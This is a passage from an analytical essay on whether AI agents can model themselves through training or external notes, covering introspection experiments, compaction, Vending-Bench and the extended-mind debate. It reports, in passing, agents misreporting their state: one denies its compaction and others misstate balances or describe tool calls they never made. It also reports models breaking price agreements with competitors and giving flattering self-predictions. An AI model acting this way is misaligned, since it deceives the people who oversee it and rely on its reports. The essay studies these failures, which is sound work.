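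Qiao and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from a prompt. They told two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to ask for knowledge whenever the models believed they couldn't choose the right action. In one published example, o1 asked for knowledge it didn't need and then made a mistake. In the other, R1 relied on its own judgement and was still wrong after reconsidering. The researchers conclude that prompting alone is far from sufficient.

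Two examples from models of that age are weak evidence for this conclusion. The comparison was also uneven, because the prompt included instructions for asking for help but nothing about where the models usually go wrong, while KnowSelf's training examples included a lot of this information. The training examples also contained the correct actions, so the trained agents learned how to do the chores as well as their own limits. A fair comparison would have listed each model's typical errors in its prompt.

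### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

If a model has information about itself that no observer can get, a note written by someone else can never fully replace it. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for such information. The researchers asked a model to predict a property of its answer to a prompt, such as the answer's second character or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. The model had to predict without written reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt separately to check the prediction.

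Before training, models were poor at predicting their own behaviour, so Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 30,000 examples of its own. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On sets of prompts that neither model had been trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o's behaviour, by 49.4% to 36.6%. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

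In a second experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about the model's own behaviour, but the model's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A written description, by contrast, would have stayed the same until someone revised it.

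The advantage disappeared on questions closer to what the retailer needs to ask. Models couldn't predict how long their answers would be or what mood a film review of theirs would have. Llama was right 74.5% of the time about whether it would abandon an answer if a user said "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally starting to produce its answer and checking that answer for the property being asked about. This would work for predicting the second character of a short answer, but not for predicting how the model would handle a 60-step job.

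Later work disputes what the result means and how far it extends. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that such internal simulation would give a model special access to its own answer, but says it wouldn't require the model to monitor its own thinking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise interprets the result as evidence that LLMs can model themselves without being aware of how they process information. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for similarity between the models it compared, and found that a model's statements about grammar matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

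Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tried a wider range of questions, including whether a given change to a prompt would change the model's answer. When they added a misleading remark to a simple maths problem, GPT-5.5 switched from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten, yet both predicted that their answer would stay the same. Reinforcement learning improved the overall scores of three open models. But in some tests a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama did, though another pair of models did have an advantage in predicting themselves. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting its own behaviour or another model's.

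When an owner is deciding which jobs to give an agent, the accuracy of the agent's description matters more than whether it draws on the agent's privileged access to itself. If a more capable model can read the agent's record and predict its failures at least as well as the agent can, the owner can have that model write the description.

### Trained or told?

*Strangers to Themselves* comes closest to comparing a model trained on facts about itself with one that reads the same kind of facts. It covers nine tests of behaviour. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure in each of many school subjects. The researchers measured each model's actual rates and asked it to predict them. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

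| Who predicts the model's behaviour | What the predictor receives | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself | Its measured record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |

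Reading its own record helped a model, but the same record helped a different model more. Models also did no worse when the question was about capable AI agents in general rather than "you". Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, with lower estimates of harmful behaviour.

The researchers also fine-tuned four models on their own records. The models got better at predicting themselves on the kinds of question they were trained on, but not on other behaviours or on more general or more specific questions. The training also changed how they behaved. A model trained to report that it gives way in 30% of cases might afterwards give way in 20%, so its self-description would already be out of date. Repeating the training could narrow the gap, though each round might change the behaviour again. The problem may be small when training changes a model only slightly. Zeng and colleagues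 periodically updated their training answers to match the changing model, and this made no significant difference.

Binder's model, by contrast, seemed to adjust its predictions when its behaviour changed. *Strangers to Themselves* offers a plausible explanation for the difference. A model computes its answer to one short prompt when it reads the prompt, so training can teach it to report something about that answer. But nothing it computes for a single prompt contains a rate over hundreds of different situations, such as "You catch 40% of garbled accents." Somebody has to run the model many times and count to find that rate. The researchers suggest that training can store the number only as a fact to look up, which doesn't change when the behaviour does.

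None of these experiments shows whether training an agent or telling it about its record leads to better work. *Strangers to Themselves* measures predictions, and KnowSelf's prompted and trained agents didn't get the same information. A direct test for the retailer would use three copies of the migration agent. The first would get no information about its record. The second would have its success rates for each type of table in its prompt, with advice on what to do about them. The third would be trained on the same rates and advice, with neither in its prompt. The retailer would then count how many tables each copied correctly, how many it handed over, and what the mistakes cost. It would also need to repeat the test after giving all three a better tool, to see which copy adjusted.

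### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation comes with part of that comparison built in, because it trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains that the same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher has the prompt *c* as well as a request *x*, and the student has only the request. Training adjusts the student until its probability of giving each answer *y* is close to the teacher's:

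student(*y* given *x*) ≈ teacher(*y* given *c* and *x*).

In the simplest version, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the student write its own answers instead, and training moves them towards what the teacher would have produced. An agent in a long job has to continue from its own earlier steps, including bad ones, so practising on its own output probably suits it better.

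The retailer could use this on the permanent part of its system prompt. The trained agent would then act as the migration agent, report to the head of IT and send tables with names to a person for checking, without reading any instructions to do so. *Doc-to-LoRA* describes lasting instructions, such as safety prompts, as prime candidates because they would otherwise take up space in the context window for as long as a product is in use.

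Context distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher model that has read the written self-description. If a list of accuracy scores hardly changes what the teacher does, the student has hardly anything to copy. Context distillation can therefore remove the need to keep the description in the prompt, but it isn't designed to make the description more effective. Training on results, as Hathidara did, doesn't have this limit, because the reward depends on what happened and not on how a model responds to a description.

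Training also makes a fact harder to update. Suppose the retailer trains in a rule that the agent may spend $400, and the finance department later raises the limit to $600. If the rule were in a file, somebody could just change the number. After distillation, there is no line to edit, and the agent may keep behaving as if it had $400. The retailer could train it again, but *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that existing methods need a separate round of optimisation for each new context, which is too slow for interactive use. It proposes a trained system that does the conversion in a single step. That would remove most of the delay, but somebody would still have to notice the change and supply the new text.

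The quicker remedy is to write "your limit is now $600" in the prompt. But that sentence would contradict the agent's trained habit and may not override it. For example, an instruction at the start of the prompt failed to stop the context anxiety that Cognition saw in Sonnet 4.5. *When Context Returns* (2026) studies a related problem, how to make distilled behaviour hold up when the original prompt is present again. The retailer faces a harder case, in which the new prompt contradicts the one it distilled.

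A mistake is also easier to find in a file than in the weights. The head of IT can open the file and see "$400", but could detect the same limit in the weights only by watching the agent turn down work it can afford. So even after a successful distillation, the retailer would have to keep the written description as a record of what it had trained into the agent and as the text to correct before training again.

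## What goes wrong when separate notes must serve a long task?

Even a well-trained agent has to read the facts that change while it works, such as how much money is left and what it has promised to whom. A longer task brings more of these facts and more decisions that depend on them. An agent that manages its notes well enough for an afternoon might therefore fail over a week, even if each note is just as good.

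### How long are agents' tasks now?

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest horizon for public models in November 2026 at up to 27 hours, on harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

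A 27-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The exact figures are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

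Agents do less well on everyday work inside AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does describe a system that can handle some research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but those tasks are well defined and done under human direction.

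METR counts a job as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system does count, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

By this standard, much of the furniture retailer's migration is a short task done 112 times. But the tables all draw on the same $400, and the promise to the accountant determines when the invoices can move. If the agent discovers on Tuesday why it has been garbling accents, it has to go back to the tables it copied on Monday. The notes have to carry these connections from one session to the next.

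### Task length, context length and memory

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, points out that researchers often confuse three properties. A task's horizon is the number of actions or decisions it takes in sequence. (METR uses the term for a model's ability measured in human hours.) Context length is how many tokens a model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is whether information from one step or session remains available at a later one.

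An agent can have a large context window, long-term memory or the ability to do long tasks without having the other two. A scaffold can take a model with a small context window through thousands of steps if it keeps summarising the history. A model with a million-token window remembers nothing from Monday if it starts Tuesday with an empty window. An agent that remembers each customer's favourite colour has long-term memory even if it only ever answers single questions.

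So METR's figure doesn't measure how well notes work. An agent that solves a 27-hour task efficiently might fit its whole history into one context window and never need notes. Notes are essential only when the history doesn't fit or the task continues in another session.

### What survives compaction, and what survives a reset?

Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, a guest post on the mathematics blog The n-Category Café, sets out compaction as an exchange between two programs. One runs the working agent. The other watches how many tokens the agent's calls use and steps in when the count passes a limit, which is 150,000 in the example. It then does the following:

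1. It pauses the agent, so that no new input arrives.
2. It asks for the contents of the context window.
3. It has a language model summarise them.
4. It puts the summary in their place.
5. It lets the agent continue.

In a context reset, the agent writes a handover file while it still has the full history. The scaffold then closes the session, opens a new one with an empty context window, and supplies the file along with the usual system prompt. In the new session, the agent reads the file, checks the current state of the work and continues.

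| | Compaction | Context reset |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over | A summary, within the same session | The handover file and anything else on disk |
| What disappears | Detail and exact wording | Everything in the window that the handover leaves out |
| What can go wrong afterwards | Habits triggered by a long session may continue | The new session may lack something it needs |
| Added cost | A call to summarise the history | More coordination between sessions, more tokens and delay |

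The promise to the accountant survives compaction only if the summary includes it, and a reset only if the handover does.

Anthropic reset Sonnet 4.5's context mainly because the model tended to finish too early. Compaction left it in what looked like the later part of a long session, whereas a reset gave it a fresh start. With Opus 4.5, which had largely lost this tendency, Rajasekaran ran each build as one continuous session and let automatic compaction shorten the history.

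Waites illustrates how losses build up over repeated summaries with the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. The summaries keep the sport but lose the gambling problem, so when the person asks for betting tips, the chatbot no longer has the information that should stop it. Waites's remedy is pinning, in which the user or the agent marks a document and the scaffold copies it word for word through every compaction. The retailer could pin the accountant's message, though it would take up some space in the window. But somebody has to recognise that the message matters before the first summary drops it.

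### An agent that denied its own compaction

Waites's first test of this program shows that an agent may know little about what has happened to its own context. With the limit set to zero, a single message triggered compaction. When Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, the agent correctly explained what compaction is but said it hadn't happened yet.

Waites asked the agent whether there was a summary in its context window, and the agent said yes and described it accurately. When asked how the summary got there, the agent said the system had provided it at the start of the conversation, as a kind of briefing. It kept to this explanation when pressed.

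The mistake is understandable, because the agent would need a record of the earlier conversation to recognise that the summary had replaced it, and compaction removes that record. Like Perry following the trail of sugar, the agent saw the evidence but didn't connect it to itself.

Waites corrected the agent's answer by having the program add a line of facts about the agent to the user's message, including a count of how often its history had been compacted. With the same model and prompts, the agent then said it had been through one compaction. Waites also suggests adding the current time and the number of tokens used.

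This is a single conversation, and the agent could almost answer the question by repeating the new line. Waites didn't test whether the count changed how the agent worked. In principle it could, because an agent with "three compactions so far" in its input has a reason to reread the original messages before it works on the invoices. But the count doesn't show which facts the summaries have dropped, and models in Wang's study of coding scaffolds rarely retrieved removed text even when they could.

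### Forty decisions

A simple calculation shows how small lapses could add up. Suppose a job contains 40 decisions, and each one depends on a fact about the agent that it has to find and that has to be current. If the chance of this going right is *p* each time, and the decisions are independent, the chance that all 40 go right is *p*⁴⁰. If something also catches and repairs a share *r* of the lapses, the chance becomes

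[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]⁴⁰.

| Success at each decision | All 40 succeed, no repairs | All 40 succeed, nine in ten lapses repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 96% |
| 95% | 13% | 82% |

The percentages are invented, but they show how much more reliable an agent must be at each decision in a longer task. With 400 decisions, it would need 99.9% at each one to keep the 67% chance. If the number of such decisions grows in proportion to the task's length, an agent must halve its rate of lapses each time the length doubles to stay equally reliable overall. The growth in METR's horizons suggests that models have improved in roughly this way, at least on the tasks METR tests.

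The calculation is too optimistic in some respects. It assumes that each decision needs only one fact, but Wednesday's decision about the invoices needed four: the budget, the promise, the missing restore command and the agent's record with accented names. If all 40 decisions needed four facts, each available 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless run would fall to 20%. The calculation also assumes that the facts agree with one another. Twenty notes make 190 pairs, and if only 1% of those pairs conflicted, the agent would have about two conflicts to sort out.

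In other respects it is too pessimistic, because many lapses do little harm. If the agent forgets that it has already checked table 12, it wastes a few minutes checking the table again. An agent may also choose correctly without the missing fact.

Assuming that lapses are independent can make the estimated share of flawless runs too low or too high. At 95% reliability per decision, a run of 40 decisions contains two lapses on average. If all the lapses fell in one run out of twenty, 95% of runs would be flawless, but if every run had exactly two, none would be. Real failures do seem to cluster. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Multiplying an average success rate can therefore mislead, much as it did with the combined skills in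 MIRROR.

The assumption about repairs probably matters most, because it changes the result so much and because some facts are far easier to check than others. Suppose the agent gets each decision right 95% of the time before any repairs. If 36 of the decisions depend on things it can verify on a server, so that nine in ten lapses are repaired, all 36 succeed 83% of the time. If the other four depend on promises that nobody checks, all four succeed 81% of the time. The four unchecked decisions are slightly more likely to include a failure than the other 36 combined, and the whole job succeeds 68% of the time. A check also has to use different evidence from the original decision. If the agent wrongly notes that a table is finished and later checks by consulting the same note, it will repeat the mistake.

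### Vending machines and full windows

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how agents cope with a simple but long job. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It had to order stock by email, have it put in the machine and set the prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens, but the model received only the most recent 30,000 tokens at any moment. For older information, it could use a scratchpad and two other forms of storage.

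The models date from early 2025, and all of them had runs that collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in cash and stock at the end, but it sold nothing in one run. The collapses often began with the same small error. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. When it tried to restock the machine, it got an error message.

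In one run, Sonnet could have recovered by waiting a few hours and looking again. Instead, it concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its money, although it had a tool for checking the balance. After a similar mistake about a delivery, o3-mini began describing tool calls without making them. The scaffold kept prompting it to use its tools, but it made no working call for about 1,300 messages.

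These runs look very different from 40 independent decisions because one false belief affected everything that followed. The damage came from the agent's failure to correct it. But recovery was possible. In one run, an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash resumed selling after it noticed the date on an email it had seen before.

Backlund and Petersson asked whether the collapses happened because the context window had filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the window filled. The correlation was 0.167, so they concluded that long input couldn't be the only explanation.

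This figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which on average stopped selling on day 25 and didn't fill its window until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Nine averages are still too few to show whether a full window causes the collapse. The correlation could also arise because an agent that does little each day will take more days to fill its window and may take more days to get into trouble.

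The researchers' other evidence is better. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window had filled, so a full window didn't end its runs immediately. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, the agents with larger windows did worse. Many collapses began when the agent misunderstood a recent delivery rather than forgetting it. Lost information may still have contributed, because an agent with a full window loses old messages every day. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad each day but never read one back.

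Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the model has tools for notes and reminders and a context window of 69,000 tokens, which the scaffold trims automatically. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that when three models ran competing machines in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182.

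Competition probably lowered that figure, so it isn't directly comparable to scores from agents that run a machine alone. Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy without competitors would earn about $63,000. The shortfall doesn't measure forgetting, because an agent that remembers everything can still set bad prices.

### Can a second agent supply the missing fact?

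If repairs matter so much, a scaffold could have another agent watch for lapses. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Remember When It Matters*. They focused on information that is stored, perhaps still in the context window, but no longer affects what the agent does. For example, an agent might read a requirement at the start of a task and violate it an hour later while fixing something else.

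The memory agent runs beside the working agent. After every step, it reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own notes. Some notes record facts, such as requirements and file locations, and others record what the working agent has tried and what happened. The memory agent also keeps a record of progress that the working agent never receives.

The memory agent first updates the notes. Then it either writes a short reminder for the working agent's next call or does nothing. The reminder applies only to that call, so reminders don't pile up in the context window. In one test, a customer claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the airline's records listed an ordinary member. The working agent paid compensation on the customer's word when it had no memory agent, but didn't when the memory agent reminded it to rely on verified records.

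Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and tried two working agents. τ²-Bench consists of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

| Test | Working agent | Success without reminders | Success with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 85 tasks | Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 85 tasks | Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
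| τ²-Bench, 278 conversations | Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench, 278 conversations | Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Sonnet's gains may come partly from a stronger model's help. When Opus 4.6 did both jobs, the reminders added only two successes on Terminal-Bench and seven on τ²-Bench. Gains this small could be due to chance, although success rose in all four comparisons.

To find out which part of the design helped, Wu and colleagues changed what Sonnet received during the customer-service conversations. They report a score of 61.2% for the full system in this comparison, slightly below the 61.8% in their main results.

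| What the working agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.0% |
| All the notes, at every step | 58.6% |
| A reminder when the memory agent chose to send one | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| Advice based on recent messages, with no stored notes | 60.8% |
| Notes found by Mem0, a general memory system | 60.8% |

Wu and colleagues favour selective reminders, because these did best when the airline, shop and telecoms groups were given equal weight. But reminders at every step led to success in one more conversation overall, so there is only weak evidence that the memory agent needs to choose when to give them. Advice without any stored notes did almost as well. It helped a lot with telecoms but made the agent worse at airline conversations than it was alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a second model review the latest messages, with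 or without notes on older ones.

A memory agent added to catch lapses can also make poor judgements of its own and do harm. When the researchers gave the job to Qwen3.5-27B without training, the working agent's average score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693. Training the memory agent raised the score to 0.734. It also raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, which the training hadn't included, from 37.6% to 41.1%.

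### Storing, retrieving and using a fact

If the retailer's agent copies the invoices too early on Tuesday, the result looks the same whatever the cause, but the fix depends on where the promise to the accountant was lost.

| Where it failed | What happened | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Monday's session never wrote the promise down | Reviewing the original messages |
| Retrieval | The promise is in a file that Tuesday's session didn't open | Loading the file automatically |
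| Use | The promise is in the context window, but the agent copies the invoices anyway | A reminder before the copy, or a lock |

Each kind of failure has occurred in some experiment. Devin's notes left out details it later needed, which is a failure of storage. The framework that Lorica described had stored the right rule but often didn't retrieve it. In MIRROR, the scores were already in the prompt but hardly changed what the models did. These results come from different agents doing different work, so they don't show which failure is most common in a single long job.

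An experiment could separate failures of storage, retrieval and use by removing one obstacle at a time. The researcher would first give the agent complete notes written by someone else, so that storage couldn't fail. Next, the researcher would place the right note in the context window just before the decision, so that retrieval couldn't fail either. Any remaining failures would be failures to use the note.

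Wu and colleagues' version with all the notes at every step comes fairly close to this. The working agent didn't have to search the notes, yet it did worse than with a reminder. This fits the idea that having a fact in view isn't enough, although the difference was only seven conversations out of 278. The memory agent may also have left something out of its notes, so the result doesn't rule out storage failures. When the researchers read the runs that used reminders, they attributed most of the remaining failures to badly judged reminders, such as a guess presented with too much confidence, rather than to missing notes.

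Some failures to use information may be deliberate. In the vending competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. The model might have lost track of the agreement, or it might have had the agreement in its context and undercut the others for profit. A reminder would help only in the first case, and the sales figures alone can't show which case it was.

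### Long jobs that worked

The best evidence that written text is enough comes from long jobs in which agents relied on it successfully. Rajasekaran gave his scaffold, running on Opus 4.6, the task of building a browser-based music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the agent that wrote the code worked coherently for more than two hours.

The planner, builder and evaluator communicated through files. One agent wrote a file, and another read it and replied in the same file or a new one. The finished program had a working mixer and a view for arranging a song, and Rajasekaran made a short piece of music with it entirely by instructing its built-in agent. The program was still far from professional software.

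The builder still had lapses. When the evaluator first tested the program, it found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls, though the written plan called for both. In the second round, it found that the record button didn't record anything. The run succeeded largely because the evaluator, a separate agent, kept comparing the program with the plan and telling the builder what was missing. In the calculation above, this kind of repair raised the figure from 13% to 82%.

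Opus 5.5 also finished *Pokémon Red* with short, current notes, so an agent can complete a long task with just a capable model and text. It is harder to judge how often this works, because the company that makes the models chose which runs to describe, and a few successes don't show how many attempts failed. It is also unclear how much the notes contributed. Chen, Wang and Qu list how much long-task ability comes from the model, and how much from the scaffold, among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

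In both jobs, the agent could also find most of the important information again. The music program's code was on disk, and the game showed the player's position and badges. An evaluator could likewise look in the retailer's new database and confirm that all 112 tables were there. But the evaluator would miss the error if the agent had copied the invoices a day before the accountant finished with them.

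## Could a model and its files together count as one integrated self-model?

So far, "external" has meant outside the model, so a promise in a memory file is external and a trained habit is not. But the furniture retailer uses an agent, and the model's weights alone couldn't migrate database tables. If the files are part of the agent, then the agent already has any fact in them, and a self-model spread across weights and files might be as good as one in the weights alone. Philosophers have debated a similar question since the 1990s: whether a person's notebook can be part of their mind.

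### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument starts with Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of imagining the turn. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare the button with an imaginary brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. If turning a shape with the implant is part of the player's thinking, it's hard to see why turning it with the button isn't, since the only obvious difference is that the button is outside the head. The general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens elsewhere.

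Clark and Chalmers then apply this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did as well, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

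Clark and Chalmers reject the view that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They argue that it would add the notebook to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, which is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the difference between the two men's beliefs is in their notebooks.

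The situation in this thought experiment is common among AI agents. Lewis (2026) points out in *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of AI agents, that two agents with identical weights can behave differently because they read different files. Two copies of the retailer's agent would be like Otto and his twin if only one had the promise to the accountant in its memory file.

### Does a memory file meet the conditions?

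Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case, and not every notebook has them. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he accepts that information automatically, and he consciously accepted it in the past, which is why it is there. They are unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary.

| Condition | Where an agent's file fits better | Where it fits worse |
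|---|---|---|
| Constant use | The scaffold puts some files into every prompt, whether or not the agent looks for them | The agent opens other files only if it decides to |
| Easy access | Once the text is in the context window, there is nothing to look up | Size limits can cut a file short, and helper agents may never receive it |
| Automatic trust | Some scaffolds present a file as instructions to follow | Others warn the model that its notes may be wrong |
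| Past endorsement | The agent wrote many of its notes itself, just after doing the work | Developers, users and attackers can write in the same file |

One agent's files can therefore differ a lot in how well they qualify as part of what it believes. An OpenClaw agent's personality file meets the condition of constant use better than Otto's notebook does, because Otto might forget to look. Its daily logs can be more like a guidebook that Otto consults once, which Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to count as part of what he believes.

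The condition of automatic trust conflicts with security. If an agent accepts whatever is in its file, there is a stronger case that the file contains the agent's beliefs, but anyone who edits the file can change those beliefs. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe new information that someone had inserted in his notebook, and do not give a definite answer. LangChain's warning that notes may be outdated or come from someone else protects an agent against such edits. But it also makes the notes more like another person's advice, so a developer who cares about security has a reason to stop a file from becoming part of the agent in Clark and Chalmers's sense.

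Past endorsement raises a problem that Otto doesn't have. When Tuesday's session reads that the invoices must stay untouched, it is reading something that Monday's session accepted, so we need to know whether the two sessions are the same agent. The weights can't settle this, because they also serve thousands of unrelated sessions. The files are the obvious link between Monday and Tuesday, but relying on them is circular, because we would be using the files to show that the agent is the same, and using that sameness to show that the files belong to it. Otto's case isn't circular, because his body lets us tell that the man who reads the notebook is the man who wrote in it, without appealing to the notebook itself.

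### Part of the agent, or a tool it uses?

Dropping the past endorsement condition would remove the circle, but Rupert (2004) shows in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* that it would also have an absurd result. Otto can phone directory enquiries whenever he needs a number, and he believes what the operator tells him. Without the condition, he would therefore already have a true belief about the number of everyone in the directory. Restoring the condition avoids this, but it gives a special role to what once went on in Otto's conscious mind. Rupert thinks this fits better with the view that minds are inside heads and make use of things outside.

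The dilemma is sharper for the retailer's agent. It can query the old server at any time and trusts the results, so if we don't require past endorsement, it would have a belief about every customer's postcode. If we do require it, the system prompt no longer counts, because the developer wrote it, even though it influences the agent more steadily than almost any other text. A developer could instead count only the text that the scaffold inserts automatically, which would include the system prompt and exclude the server. But this would also exclude every note the agent has to search for, and large memory stores consist mostly of such notes.

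Rupert also distinguishes two hypotheses about cognition. According to the *embedded* hypothesis, people's thinking depends heavily on their surroundings. Someone looking for a friend in an otherwise empty room needs no detailed mental picture of the room, because anything that moves must be the friend. According to the *extended* hypothesis, the surroundings are part of the thinking. Dependence alone doesn't establish the extended hypothesis. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. Rupert argues that if both hypotheses explain the evidence equally well, we should prefer the embedded one because it requires fewer changes to existing theory.

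The embedded description also has a practical advantage for agents. Clark and Chalmers could leave the notebook out of their explanations because Otto consults it so reliably. Much of the trouble with agents occurs between the file and the decision, since an agent may not open a note, believe it or apply it. An engineer who left out that step couldn't tell which of these failures to fix. This doesn't prove that the file is outside the agent, because psychologists also separate storing a memory from retrieving it, and both happen in one brain.

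In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object to the reasoning itself, saying that Clark and others slide from "this thing interacts closely with a thinker" to "this thing is part of the thinker". To illustrate, they ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and have Clark answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. The nerves that lead to a muscle interact closely with it but aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a thinker depends on its nature, and they propose that thinking must involve content that doesn't come from social convention. The word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, but people can't decide by agreement what a group of brain cells represents.

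Clark, in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, replies that a single brain cell doesn't think either. He is asking when something is part of a thinking system rather than merely used by it, and a part need not be able to think by itself. He imagines Martians whose brains store exact pictures of pages they have seen, so that they can read them later. We would surely count this storage as part of their minds, even though the words in the pictures have only conventional meanings, like those in Otto's notebook.

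This dispute matters less for a memory file than it first appears. It is controversial whether a language model's internal states have any meaning of their own. If they don't, Adams and Aizawa's test excludes both the weights and the files, so it can't distinguish between them. The definition of a self-model used here is also less demanding than their test, since it requires only a representation that the agent uses in deciding what to do. But their warning about coupling still applies, because an agent may constantly read ten files that don't form a single self-model.

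### From extended memory to extended self

Clark and Chalmers end by suggesting that if Otto's beliefs extend into his notebook, so does Otto. Heersmink (2016) develops this suggestion in *Distributed selves*. He starts from the idea that our memories of our own lives partly make us who we are. If some of those memories are stored in objects, part of the self is too.

Heersmink's main examples are people with memory disorders who use a SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck that takes pictures automatically. Looking through the pictures later helps some of them recall events they otherwise couldn't. Heersmink argues that if someone can retrieve a memory only with an external cue, the cue is part of their memory system. He thinks that how deeply such a record becomes part of a person depends on how available it is, how often they use it, how easily they can edit it, and how well it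 fits the story they tell about their life.

It also matters who chooses the contents. In one study he describes, the partners of five people with memory problems selected and narrated 24 of the pictures. Three of the five preferred the complete, unedited set, and one was annoyed that her partner had chosen what mattered to him. An agent's summary can fail in a similar way, whether or not the agent feels anything, because whoever writes it chooses facts for their own purposes.

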